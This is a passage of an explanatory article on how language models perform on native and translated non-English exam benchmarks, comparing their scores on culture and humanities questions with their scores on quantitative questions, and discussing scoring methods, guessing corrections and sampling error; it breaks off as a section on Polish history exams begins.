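# Cultural knowledge and quantitative reasoning of language models in non-English exams

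## What the exams ask and how models are scored

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and researchers often measure what they can do by giving them exams. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, so anyone can test a new model on it and compare scores. The best-known benchmarks are in English, but researchers have since built others in Portuguese, Urdu, Arabic, Estonian and dozens more languages, often from exams that local students take.

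The results from these exams conflict. On several of them, models answer history, literature and civics questions well and do much worse in mathematics and physics. On others the order reverses, and the newest models score high on both kinds of question. The disagreement is about the subject gap, which is a model's accuracy on humanities or culture questions minus its accuracy on quantitative questions in the same exam. A quantitative question is one that takes several dependent steps to answer, usually in mathematics, physics or chemistry. A model that scores 90% in history and 65% in mathematics has a subject gap of 25 points, and a negative gap means that the model does better on the quantitative questions. How informative the gap is depends on where the questions came from and what the model could do before answering.

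### Native and translated exams

A native exam is one originally written in the target language for local candidates. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) gathers 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from school and university exams, professional certification exams in fields such as law and medicine, and tests for regional licences, including driving licences. An earlier collection, *M3Exam*, draws 12,317 questions in nine languages from official exams at three levels of schooling. Other benchmarks cover a single country. For example, *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) compiles five Brazilian university entrance exams.

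INCLUDE and Alvorada-Bench both leave out questions that depend on a picture. This is a substantial omission, since about 23% of the questions in M3Exam need one. A text-only exam excludes geometry problems with figures and history questions with maps, so a model's mathematics score covers only the mathematics questions that don't need an image.

Translating an English benchmark is cheaper, and the usual choice is MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced this set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. Graduate students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for American graduate-school and medical licensing exams.

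A translated MMLU keeps its American content. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators review 2,850 of the questions, 50 from each subject, and found that 28% required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. Among the questions that required knowledge of a place, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. A model that takes MMLU in Swahili therefore still answers questions about US history, and a high humanities score on that test is very weak evidence that it knows anything about Kenya or Tanzania.

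Translated tests sometimes rank models differently from native ones. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) compares the rankings of 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on native benchmarks in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Swedish MMLU agreed closely (0.89) with a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, but agreement fell to 0.51 on questions about Swedish people and events. After the researchers controlled for model size and general reading ability in Swedish, the translated score still helped predict results on the entrance and licensing exams, but it added nothing significant for the Swedish facts. The facts test was also the only one in the study without answer options, so the format may explain part of the drop, and agreement was still 0.85 on a Norwegian quiz full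 of local culture. Translated MMLU looks like a fair substitute for a native exam that covers the same curriculum, but a less reliable one for tests of local knowledge.

### How a model gives its answer

Most of these exams are multiple choice because a program can mark them. The model receives a text prompt containing the question and its lettered options. A zero-shot prompt adds only instructions. A few-shot prompt begins with solved examples, typically five for MMLU, which mainly show the model the answer format the program requires.

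In the original MMLU procedure, the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, then takes the most probable letter as the answer. Not being able to write anything down is probably no great handicap when the question asks for the date of a treaty, but it means the model must calculate the yield of a chemical reaction without writing out any intermediate results.

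Details of the marking program can also change scores enough to make it risky to compare figures from different publications. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, compares three versions of the program on the same MMLU questions. LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% when the program checked which letter the model would produce, and 48.8% when it compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Falcon-40B scored lower than LLaMA-65B under the first method but higher under the second.

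Alternatively, the model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Researchers can prompt this by adding an instruction such as "let's think step by step". The program then extracts the final letter from the text. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) on problems with checkable answers.

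Many current models can run with thinking on or off, so readers need to know the setting as well as the model to interpret a score or a gap in scores between subjects. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested eighteen models with thinking off or at its lowest setting, and warn that their scores are lower than those developers publish with thinking on.

Some benchmarks have no multiple-choice options. For *MultiNRC*, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese write 1,055 reasoning questions, each with a short reference answer. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each response matched the reference, and it agreed with human markers more than 95% of the time. Short, objective answers make this kind of marking possible. *MAWARITH*, a collection of 12,500 Arabic cases in Islamic inheritance law, involves longer solutions.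 Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026) score each stage of these, because a mark for the final answer alone cannot separate a model that picked the wrong heirs from one that applied the law correctly but made an arithmetic error in the last step. They are also wary of model judges, since the wording of the judge's instructions can change the verdict.

### Guessing and small samples

A model that picks at random among k options gets 1/k of them right. Suppose it knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy is then p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives the correction for guessing:

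corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for chance turns an accuracy of 60% on five-option questions into (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 50%. With four options, the same 60% becomes about 47%. Negative marking, one of several schemes that *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) borrows from education, gives the same result. A right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of options, so a blind guess earns nothing on average. On 100 five-option questions with no blanks, 60 right answers earn 60 points and 40 wrong ones lose 10, for a score of 50.

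When every question in an exam has the same number of options, the correction widens the gap between subjects but doesn't change which one leads. On four-option questions, a raw gap of 15 points becomes 20. When the number of options varies, the correction can change which subject leads. For example, a model that scores 60% on four-option history questions and 58% on five-option mathematics questions does two points better in history before the correction and almost one point worse after it. For this reason, *MuseBench* (2026), a test of audiovisual arts understanding, applies the correction question by question. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a similar rescaling, which sets random guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100 before the company averages different benchmarks into one ranking.

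The formula assumes that models guess blindly, but often they don't. A model that can rule out two of five options and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. To measure how much this raises scores, Eltahir and colleagues pooled all twenty options from five questions about the same reading passage and asked the model to match each question with its answer. This gave each question many more plausible wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 3 points for the strongest model and 24 points for the weakest. The standard correction does not account for this kind of guessing, so weak models' scores probably remain too high even after it is applied.

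Exam scores also have sampling error, because an exam contains only a sample of the questions it could have asked, and a different sample would have given a different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy s on n independent questions as √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 59% on 100 questions, this is √(0.59 × 0.41 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 49% to 69%.

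The gap between a model's scores in two subjects includes the error in both scores. If the same model scores 70% on 100 history questions, the gap is 11 points, with a standard error of nearly 7 and a confidence interval from about −2 to 24. That exam alone is not enough to say with confidence which subject the model is better at.

Samples of this size are normal once an exam is broken down by subject. MMLU has only 100 test questions per subject as a minimum, and the main evaluation subset of INCLUDE has at most 50 science and mathematics questions per language. With 50 questions, the standard error on a 59% score is 7 points. The error is larger when questions share a passage, because a model that misreads the passage tends to get several of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. Correcting for guessing doesn't help, because it rescales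 the error along with the score. At ordinary sample sizes, a gap of 25 points is still too large to be explained by these errors, but a gap of 5 points in one subject of one language generally is not.

### Local or shared, recall or several steps

The phrase "culture against mathematics" runs together two distinctions. One concerns where the knowledge holds. A local question needs knowledge of one country, region or culture (datasets label it "region-specific" or "culturally sensitive"), while a shared question has the same answer everywhere ("region-agnostic" or "culturally agnostic"). The other concerns what the model has to do. A recall question takes one remembered fact, whatever its subject. Other questions take several steps, each of which depends on the one before. Crossing the two gives four kinds of question:

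| | Recall of one fact | Several dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | On what date does Mexico celebrate the Día de la Candelaria? (2 February) | Under Islamic law, how do a mother and a daughter divide an estate if they are the only heirs? (one quarter and three quarters) |
| **Shared** | What carries glucose into a muscle cell? (transporter proteins called GLUT4) | How many litres of sulfur dioxide does acid release from 390 g of calcium sulfite, 25% of it impurities, at 2 atmospheres and 300 K? (30) |

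The calcium sulfite problem comes from a Brazilian engineering entrance exam. A candidate has to subtract the impurities, convert grams to moles and then apply the gas law, and an error at any step makes the answer wrong. The inheritance problem also has steps that depend on one another. The law prescribes one sixth for the mother and one half for the daughter, which leaves a third of the estate unassigned. A further rule returns that third to them in proportion to their shares, one part to three. The arithmetic requires only primary-school fractions, but a candidate can't start it without knowing the law.

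A longer problem can also depend on a local fact. One MultiNRC question requires choosing 2026 flight dates to Cancún that put the traveller there for Candelaria and allow two full weekends on the beach. A model must get both the date of the feast and the count of weekends right. Mathematics involves plenty of recall too. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but gave (1 + 1) × 2 as 3.

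Questions from real exams are spread very unevenly across the four cells. In MMLU, Singh and colleagues classed 68% of the humanities questions as culturally sensitive, but only about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics. History and physics questions therefore differ in locality, and usually in the number of steps as well, so a model's higher score in history doesn't show which difference is responsible. Romanou and colleagues report the same problem in their own data. They assigned the regional labels by exam topic, so the results don't separate a model's difficulty with a region from its difficulty with a subject.

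The published results can therefore be read in three ways. Models may know the culture but fail at calculation. They may instead be weaker on local knowledge, even if the averages by subject suggest otherwise. Or the mathematics gap may have come from how and when researchers tested the models.

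## The case that models know the culture but fail at calculation

On this view, language models learn a country's history, literature and politics from their training text, but calculation holds them back. The evidence is that the same model, answering native exams in the same language under the same instructions, does very well in history and much worse in mathematics. Poor Portuguese or ignorance of Brazil ought to hurt most in questions about Brazilian history, so if history scores are high, the problem is probably something else.

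### Five Brazilian entrance exams

Godoy took the 4,515 questions of Alvorada-Bench from 126 sittings of five exams held between 1981 and 2025. The largest share, 36%, comes from ENEM, the national exam that millions of school leavers sit every year. The FUVEST and UNICAMP exams admit students to two leading universities in São Paulo state. IME and ITA are the entrance exams of two engineering institutes, one military and one for aeronautics. Mathematics makes up 17% of the questions and the human sciences (history, geography, sociology and philosophy) 28%.

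In August 2025 Godoy asked twenty models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek every question three times, once with each of three prompts. One prompt asked for the answer, another told the model to act as a high-achieving Brazilian student, and the third asked it to reason step by step. Changing the prompt moved no model's accuracy by more than 1.6 percentage points. However, all three prompts limited the reply to four short fields: the chosen letter, the model's confidence, the difficulty of the question and the kind of thinking it required. A model told to reason step by step therefore had nowhere to write the steps, unless it was a reasoning model, which works through the problem before replying.

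The twenty models averaged 93.9% accuracy in the human sciences and 62.7% in mathematics. They also scored lower on the exams that require much more computation. They averaged 86.2% on ENEM and 86.1% on UNICAMP, which cover the whole school curriculum, but only 68.1% on ITA and 61.4% on IME. The 25-point drop from ENEM to IME is too large for sampling error to explain, even though only 147 of the questions come from IME.

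Godoy also compares questions by the kind of thinking they require, using Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use to classify tasks, which runs from remembering and understanding, through applying and analysing, to evaluating and creating. The models averaged 92.4% on remembering, 69.7% on applying and 87.8% on evaluating. The dip at applying suggests a specific problem with using a method, because accuracy should have kept falling if models were generally worse at more demanding thinking. However, each model classified the questions itself, in the same reply as its answer. GPT-4.1 Nano scored 39.8% on application questions and O3 Pro 97.6%, but the two models may have put different questions in that category.

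In his discussion, Godoy writes that accuracy falls below 70% in physics and chemistry as well as in mathematics, but his totals confirm this only for mathematics. He gives no separate score for either science. To reach the overall average of 81.3%, the models would have needed about 71% in the natural sciences even if they had answered every language question correctly, and roughly 75% with a more realistic 91% in languages. The natural sciences include biology, so physics and chemistry could both be below 70% only if biology was well above it.

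The results for individual models considerably weaken Godoy's conclusion that multi-step reasoning is a key failure of current systems. O3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 93.8% in mathematics, and DeepSeek Reasoner scored 93.7%. O3's overall accuracy was 94.6%, which implies about 95% on the human sciences and languages taken together, so its gap was only about one point. The 62.7% average in mathematics combines eight models from OpenAI's and DeepSeek's reasoning lines with twelve others that did far worse. If those eight averaged between 85% and 94%, the other twelve averaged between 42% and 48%. A different choice of models would have given a very different gap on the same questions. Godoy's conclusion fairly described most of the conventional models in 2025, but not O3.

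It's also unclear how much Brazilian culture the 93.9% measures. Godoy concludes that models understand Machado de Assis, the nineteenth-century Brazilian novelist, as readily as Shakespeare. But he doesn't report separate scores for questions that need local knowledge, and some humanities questions clearly don't need it. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) reprints one from the 2022 ENEM about two sisters born in Lebanon to Syrian parents. Neither country would register them, and the candidate has to choose the word for their situation (stateless).

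A smaller problem with Godoy's comparison is that the students and the models answered different questions. The models took the 2024 ENEM, while the student scores come from data that Locatelli and colleagues compiled on the 2022 exam. In that comparison, all twenty models beat the students in humanities, languages and natural sciences, and the weakest model trailed them only in mathematics.

### When models write out their answers

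*BLUEX v2*, a June 2026 benchmark by Santos, Bonás and colleagues, lets models show their working. It uses the second round of the entrance exams for UNICAMP and the University of São Paulo, in which candidates write their answers in full. The researchers split 395 questions from 2022 to 2025 into 919 parts, excluded 39 whose official answers contained images, and gave the remaining 880 to 21 models. Sabiá-4, a Brazilian language model, broke each official answer into separate points and checked every response for them. For example, a response that makes two of the three expected points about muscle contraction scores 6.67 out of 10.

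The models still scored lowest in mathematics, averaging 7.29 out of 10. They averaged 7.42 in physics, 8.32 in history and 8.52 in philosophy, their best subject. The gap is much smaller than in Alvorada-Bench, but it can't be the result of making models choose an answer letter before working through the problem.

Santos and colleagues also had human annotators tag each question with the abilities it requires. The models averaged 7.52 on mathematical reasoning and 8.30 on Brazilian knowledge. The second score is better evidence about culture than a general humanities score, because annotators picked out the questions that require knowledge of Brazil. The models scored slightly higher on those questions than on questions tagged for prior knowledge of any kind (8.04), so as a group they show no special weakness on Brazilian content. However, the Brazilian knowledge tag covers only 122 parts,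 and the researchers advise caution. They add that the smaller open models still lag on these questions, which they attribute to missing knowledge.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives scores out of 100 for seven of them.

| Model | Mathematics | History | Philosophy | Philosophy minus mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.6 | 55.5 | 61.0 | 30.4 |
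| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.1 | 77.0 | 83.3 | 23.2 |
| Sabiá-4 | 79.7 | 89.8 | 91.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1 | 85.1 | 88.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.3 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.5 | 86.6 | 89.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 92.2 | 93.2 | 6.5 |

The gap shrinks from about 30 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 6.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the highest overall score. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both have about 8 billion parameters, yet Qwen3-8B scored more than 50 points higher in mathematics and had a gap of under 7 points. Qwen3.5-27B even scored slightly higher in physics (87.1) than in history.

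For the best models, the exam is barely large enough to detect the remaining gap. Philosophy has only 63 parts. If each part were marked either right or wrong, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 6.5-point gap would run from about −1 to 14. Its lead in history over mathematics is 5.5 points, and with 270 history parts the interval only just excludes zero. These intervals are approximate, because partial marks make them too wide and parts that belong to the same question make them too narrow. Each part also counts under two subjects on average, which makes differences between subjects harder to detect. All 21 models scored higher in history than in mathematics, but they answered the same questions, so this could also mean that these particular mathematics questions were harder.

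The marking is the weakest part of the study. Sabiá-4 wrote the marking points, applied them and was one of the 21 models tested. Its developer, Maritaca AI, employs some of the researchers and supplied the credits that paid for the marking. Two people independently marked a sample of responses as a check. They agreed with each other on 94.5% of the points, while one agreed with Sabiá-4 on 89.5% and the other on 87%. Most of Sabiá-4's errors were too lenient. It gave its own answers 8.60, which put it outside the top five, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured them.

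Sabiá-4's marking could rank the models fairly and still distort the gap between subjects. The human check covered responses to only 11 exam parts, far too few to show whether Sabiá-4 marks essays more leniently than calculations. If it does, some of the gap comes from the marking.

Images may also contribute to the lower scores in mathematics and physics. About 56% of the questions include an image, and all the models received a description of it written by another model. Scores were 0.54 points lower on average for questions with images. If the mathematics and physics questions depend on diagrams more than the philosophy questions do, some of the gap may come from the images rather than from calculation.

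### Older results from Spain, Mexico and Vietnam

Past Brazilian exams are public, so models may have seen the answers in training, and Godoy treats his scores as upper bounds for that reason. Spain offers a cleaner test. Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues (2024), in *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams*, used 1,003 multiple-choice questions from the access course for over-25s at UNED, a Spanish distance-learning university. UNED doesn't normally release the answers. The researchers told twelve models to reply with only a letter and then corrected the scores for guessing, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). These are some of the results in Spanish:

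| Subject | Claude-3-Opus | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Psychology | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Literature | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Spanish Language | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Advanced Mathematics | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

All four models did better in literature than in mathematics, and leaked answer keys are unlikely to explain the gap. The advanced paper has only 24 questions, so each score on it has a standard error of about 0.15. The weakness also appeared in English. On MMLU questions with the same kind of prompt, Claude-3-Opus scored 0.91 in world history and 0.40 in high-school mathematics.

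But the models' best subject was a science, biochemistry. Sánchez Salido and colleagues describe its questions as mostly memorisation, and many of them contain chemical formulas, which suggests that formulas alone are not the obstacle in mathematics. Spanish Language was about as hard as mathematics for Claude-3-Opus and Llama-3-70B. One of its questions asks which of four short sentences uses written accents correctly. The researchers suggest that models struggle here because they process text in chunks called tokens and don't really distinguish individual letters or words. The scores fit a divide between recall questions and other questions much better than a divide between culture and science. They also give little direct evidence about culture, since the exam has no history paper.

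The results from 2023 are more mixed. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models for Spanish Language* (Miranda, Pichardo-Lagunas and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on three sample admission exams from Mexico's National Polytechnic Institute. Across the three exams, GPT-3.5 scored 69% in history and 56% in mathematics, while Bard scored 77% and 46%. But GPT-3.5 did better in physics (72%) than in history, and no better in Spanish reading and writing (56%) than in mathematics. The history scores are rough because the exams contain only 39 history questions in total.

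For Vietnam, Dao, Le and colleagues (2023), in *VNHSGE*, compiled questions from the national high-school graduation exam and similar tests. They tried two chatbots on five exams per subject, one for each year from 2019 to 2023. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, while Microsoft's BingChat ran on GPT-4 and could search the web. Their average scores, in per cent, were:

| Subject | ChatGPT | BingChat |
|---|---|---|
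| Mathematics | 58.8 | 60.0 |
| Physics | 61.0 | 66.0 |
| Chemistry | 48.0 | 52.5 |
| Biology | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| History | 56.5 | 88.5 |
| Geography | 61.5 | 79.5 |
| Civic education | 70.5 | 85.5 |
| Literature (essays) | 68.0 | 56.8 |
| English | 79.2 | 92.4 |

Dao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT and BingChat reach a human level in literature, English, history, geography and civics, and have room to improve in mathematics and the sciences. But ChatGPT scored slightly lower in history than in mathematics, a difference well within sampling error. Only BingChat scored much higher in history, and the researchers note that it may have found published answers online. BingChat also scored lower on its literature essays than in mathematics.

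One part of the Vietnamese data does support the view that models fail at calculation. In the exams of 2019 to 2021, students averaged between 4.3 and 5.2 out of 10 in history and between 5.6 and 6.7 in mathematics. BingChat was stronger in history, scoring at least 82.5% there and at most 66% in mathematics. Its weaker mathematics therefore doesn't simply reflect what students find difficult, although the comparison is loose because every student sits mathematics and only some sit history.

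Dao and colleagues also compared the chatbots' performance at four levels of difficulty, from plain knowledge to "high application". Both did reasonably well on the easier history questions but often failed the harder ones, which require candidates to compare events or judge their significance. The same happened in civics, where the hardest questions describe a situation involving several people and candidates must work out who broke which law. About 80% of the history questions are at the two easier levels, while half of the physics questions are practical or applied. Part of the difference between subjects may therefore come from how many hard questions each exam contains.

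### Why calculation would be the harder part

Godoy attributes the high humanities scores to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. He argues that if the collection contains enough Portuguese, the model absorbs Brazilian history and literature without being deliberately taught them. Santos and colleagues likewise take the high scores on Brazilian knowledge as a sign that recent models have absorbed enough Brazilian material. This is plausible, but both groups inferred what was in the training data from the exam results, without inspecting the data.

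Santos and colleagues attribute the low mathematics scores to the way errors spread. A single early slip in algebra or unit conversion ruins the answer, whereas an essay with one mistaken claim can still earn most of its marks. Their exam may have reinforced this effect, because when a question had several parts, the prompt for each later part included the model's own answers to the earlier ones. A wrong value in part (a) could therefore carry over into part (b). Miranda and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2023. GPT-3.5 and Bard handled familiar problems with a known formula but had more trouble with word problems, where they could set out sensible steps and still go wrong when substituting the values.

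A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model gets any single step right 95% of the time, and a recall question takes one step while a mathematics problem takes ten. If errors are independent and the model never catches them, it answers 95% of the recall questions correctly but only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the mathematics problems. These figures are close to Godoy's averages for the human sciences and mathematics. Real errors aren't independent, and a model that checks its work can recover from some of them, so the match is only weak evidence. The same assumptions imply that the gap should shrink quickly as models become more reliable. With 99% accuracy on each step, the model would solve about 90% of the ten-step problems, and the gap would fall from 35 points to 9.

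## The case that local knowledge is the weaker side

On the opposite reading, models are weaker on local knowledge because they can carry less of it over from other languages. The gas laws are the same everywhere, so a model that learned chemistry mostly from English text can apply them to a question in Urdu, as long as it can read the question. It can't do the same with the conventions of Urdu poetry, because little English text covers them. Models should therefore do best in science and worst in subjects specific to one place. The high humanities scores in Brazil would then mostly reflect how much Portuguese text there is on the internet.

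### School questions in Urdu

The strongest support comes from Pakistan. In *URDUMMLU*, Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) assembled 26,389 multiple-choice questions in Urdu, about half from exams for grades 9 to 12 and the rest from exam-preparation websites. The exam papers came without answers, so two annotators answered each question separately, and the researchers kept only those on which they agreed. They gave the full set to thirty models, once with instructions in English and once in Urdu. The models had to reply with only the letter and text of the chosen option.

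With English instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 97.4% of the science and mathematics questions correctly but only 68.8% of the humanities questions, a subject gap of about −29 points if all of science counts as quantitative. Many other models lost 25 to 40 points on the subjects centred on Urdu. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the best model overall at about 90%, still lost 12 points between science and the humanities. The main exceptions to this pattern were weak models that also did badly in science. Changing the language of the instructions shifted scores by less than one point for most models that followed the reply format.

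The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the models, with English instructions.

| Model | Mathematics | Pakistan studies | Islamic studies | Urdu grammar | Urdu language | Urdu literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 98.7 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 88.3 | 89.2 | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8 | 88.7 | 91.7 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.2 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 79.5 | 77.4 | 56.7 |
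| GPT-5.4 | 92.8 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.6 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.4 | 77.2 | 76.2 | 64.8 | 62.9 | 46.3 |

Tabassum and colleagues report the same order of difficulty across nearly all capable models, with Islamic studies easiest, then Urdu grammar, Urdu language and Urdu literature. Grammar and language are close enough to swap places for Gemini-3.5-Flash and GPT-5.4, but literature comes last for all six models. Sampling error can't explain literature's last place, because with 5,859 literature questions the standard error is well under one point. After correction for guessing, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 56.7% in literature falls to about 42%.

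Literature also makes up more than half of the humanities questions. Without it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would score about 83% in the humanities, and its headline gap would shrink by half, to about −15 points. Pakistan studies is as local as any subject in the benchmark, yet the model scored nearly 92% there. The best models seem to have quite good knowledge of Pakistan but much weaker knowledge of Urdu literature. Weaker models vary more. Qwen3.6-27B scored 23 points lower in Pakistan studies than in mathematics, while Llama-3.3-70B scored about 77% in both.

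The contrast with Brazil arises partly because the two benchmarks group subjects differently. Godoy's human sciences include geography and sociology, but Tabassum and colleagues put both under social sciences, together with civics and Pakistan studies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored between 92% and 95% in all four, so on comparable subjects it did about as well in Urdu as the Brazilian average of 93.9%. The gap is much larger in mathematics, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 98% and Godoy's twenty models averaged 62.7%. His average includes weaker models from 2025, and the Urdu science questions are short and mostly at school level, so neither figure is much evidence about the other country's exam.

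Tabassum and colleagues list training exposure, the mix of sources, the difficulty of the questions and the quality of the answer key as possible causes of the gap, but their design can't separate them. The answer key is probably not the main cause. Gemini-3.5-Flash agreed with it on 80% of the literature questions, so errors in the key could explain at most roughly 20 of the 43 points that DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost.

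Psychometrics, a set of aptitude puzzles such as analogies, number series and logical patterns, had the lowest top score of any subject, at 57.3%. It isn't about culture, so this result is some evidence against the view that local knowledge is the main weakness. The next lowest social science was current affairs, where the best models reached about 78%, probably because many questions concern events after the models' training data ends.

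### Exams for government jobs in India

UrduMMLU follows several older collections of native questions. In 2023, the title of the paper on IndoMMLU, an Indonesian benchmark, could still say that language models "only pass primary school exams" in Indonesia. ArabicMMLU followed in 2024, and Romanou and colleagues later reused its questions in INCLUDE. IndoMMLU and ArabicMMLU came out about two years or more before the newest models in the Urdu results.

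*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark from the same period, covers India with 79,617 questions in ten Indian languages and English, mostly from exams for the civil service, the police, the railways and other public employers. The researchers tested more than forty models, and GPT-4o scored highest, averaging about 75%. In their summary, they report that models do worse in arts, humanities, law and governance than in science.

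The results by subject support this for only some models. The table averages three strong models' scores over the ten Indian languages, weighting each language equally.

| Subject | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Pro | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and culture | 81.3 | 58.3 | 66.0 |
| History | 79.8 | 65.6 | 71.0 |
| Law and ethics | 80.0 | 63.4 | 70.7 |
| Biology | 83.3 | 76.8 | 67.5 |
| Chemistry | 79.0 | 78.4 | 69.0 |
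| Physics | 67.7 | 74.3 | 66.3 |
| Engineering | 69.2 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 61.1 | 55.9 | 44.7 |
| Language studies | 57.7 | 51.5 | 47.1 |

Gemini-1.5-Pro fits the summary fairly well. Its physics score was about 9 points above its history score and 16 points above its arts and culture score. GPT-4o instead scored 12 points higher in history than in physics, and Llama-3.1-70B also did better in history and law than in physics. Verma and colleagues drew their conclusion from broad domains and mainly from open models, and such averages can hide a reversal in the strongest model. The test conditions may also have lowered the physics scores. The program scored Llama by comparing the probabilities of the answer texts, so the model could not work through the problems first, and the other two models had to reply in a fixed format.

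Translation is a bigger problem for using MILU as evidence about local knowledge. When a subject had fewer than 100 questions in a language, the researchers used GPT-4o to translate more from the English set. About 30% of the questions across the ten Indian languages are translations, and in Punjabi 83% are. The English questions also come from Indian exams, so they are less foreign than translated MMLU questions, but they are unlikely to cover much that is specific to Punjab.

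Hindi is the best language to check because fewer than 1% of its questions are translations. In Hindi, Gemini-1.5-Pro no longer scored higher in physics (74.0%) than in history (74.2%), and GPT-4o still scored 9 points higher in history. Gemini did score slightly lower in law (71.4%) and in arts and culture (69.9%) than in physics.

Language studies supports this reading better. Of the nine subjects in the table, it was the weakest for GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro and the second weakest for Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o scored 92% on the English questions in this subject and 61.5% on the Hindi ones. The Hindi questions are different and may be harder, which could explain some of the drop. But the same weakness appears in Urdu, and Spanish Language was among the harder papers for models at UNED. A language's grammar, spelling and usage may be harder for models to learn than facts about the country where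 people speak it.

### Regional labels in INCLUDE

Romanou and colleagues tried to measure local knowledge directly by labelling each exam in INCLUDE. They classed 34.4% of the questions as region-agnostic. Another 18.8% are explicitly regional because they depend on local law, regulation or procedure, such as clinical guidelines or licensing rules. Cultural questions, about a region's history, language or social norms, make up 16.4%. The remaining 30.4% are implicitly regional, a catch-all for subjects such as business, where practice may differ between countries even if the theory doesn't.

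Of the three groups of regional questions, GPT-4o did worst on cultural ones and next worst on explicitly regional ones. It had particular trouble with professional certification exams, averaging 68.6%. In Persian, it scored 43.2% on these exams but over 66% in geography and sociology. In Greek, it averaged 71.3% overall but 54.1% on medical licensing questions. A model that knows plenty of medicine could still fail a licensing exam if the correct answers depend on national guidelines.

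However, the region-agnostic questions were also among the hardest, and mathematics and chemistry had the lowest average scores of all subjects. INCLUDE therefore partly supports both sides, since its averages by subject resemble Godoy's but its results within the regional groups suggest missing local knowledge. Comparing cultural questions with region-agnostic ones, though, largely means comparing history with mathematics.

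History allows a fairer test, since some countries examine their own history and world history separately. Romanou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's results on the two kinds of exam, using 11,148 questions. The model did better on world history in every language that had both, except Telugu. Trouble with calculation can't explain the gap, since both exams test history. A difference in difficulty still might, because an Armenian exam on Armenian history probably goes into more detail than one that has to cover the whole world.

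GPT-4o scored 79.0% when it wrote out its steps, up from 77.3%, with the largest gains in professional and science exams and the smallest in licence and humanities exams. This is roughly what one would expect if a chain of thought helps a model combine facts but can't supply a fact it never learned.

Two other models did much worse with a chain of thought. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 70.6% to 60.6% and Qwen2.5-14B from 61.4% to 47.3%, with the largest drops in the more mathematical subjects. Aya-Expanse-32B lost about one point. The prompts without a chain of thought included five solved examples, while the prompts with one had none, so these results don't show that working things out harms mathematics. Romanou and colleagues also found that models often ignored the required answer format, so some of the lost marks may reflect the form of the answer rather than its content.

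### Polish history, where every model passes

A Polish exam gives a second comparison within one subject, with much newer models. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, tested eight models on the history papers of the *matura*, the Polish school-leaving exam, from 2023 to 2025. The papers contain 112 questions, mostly short-answer questions about a text, picture, map or table, and each paper ends with an essay. The models answered every question three times, and an experienced examiner checked the marks against the official guidelines.

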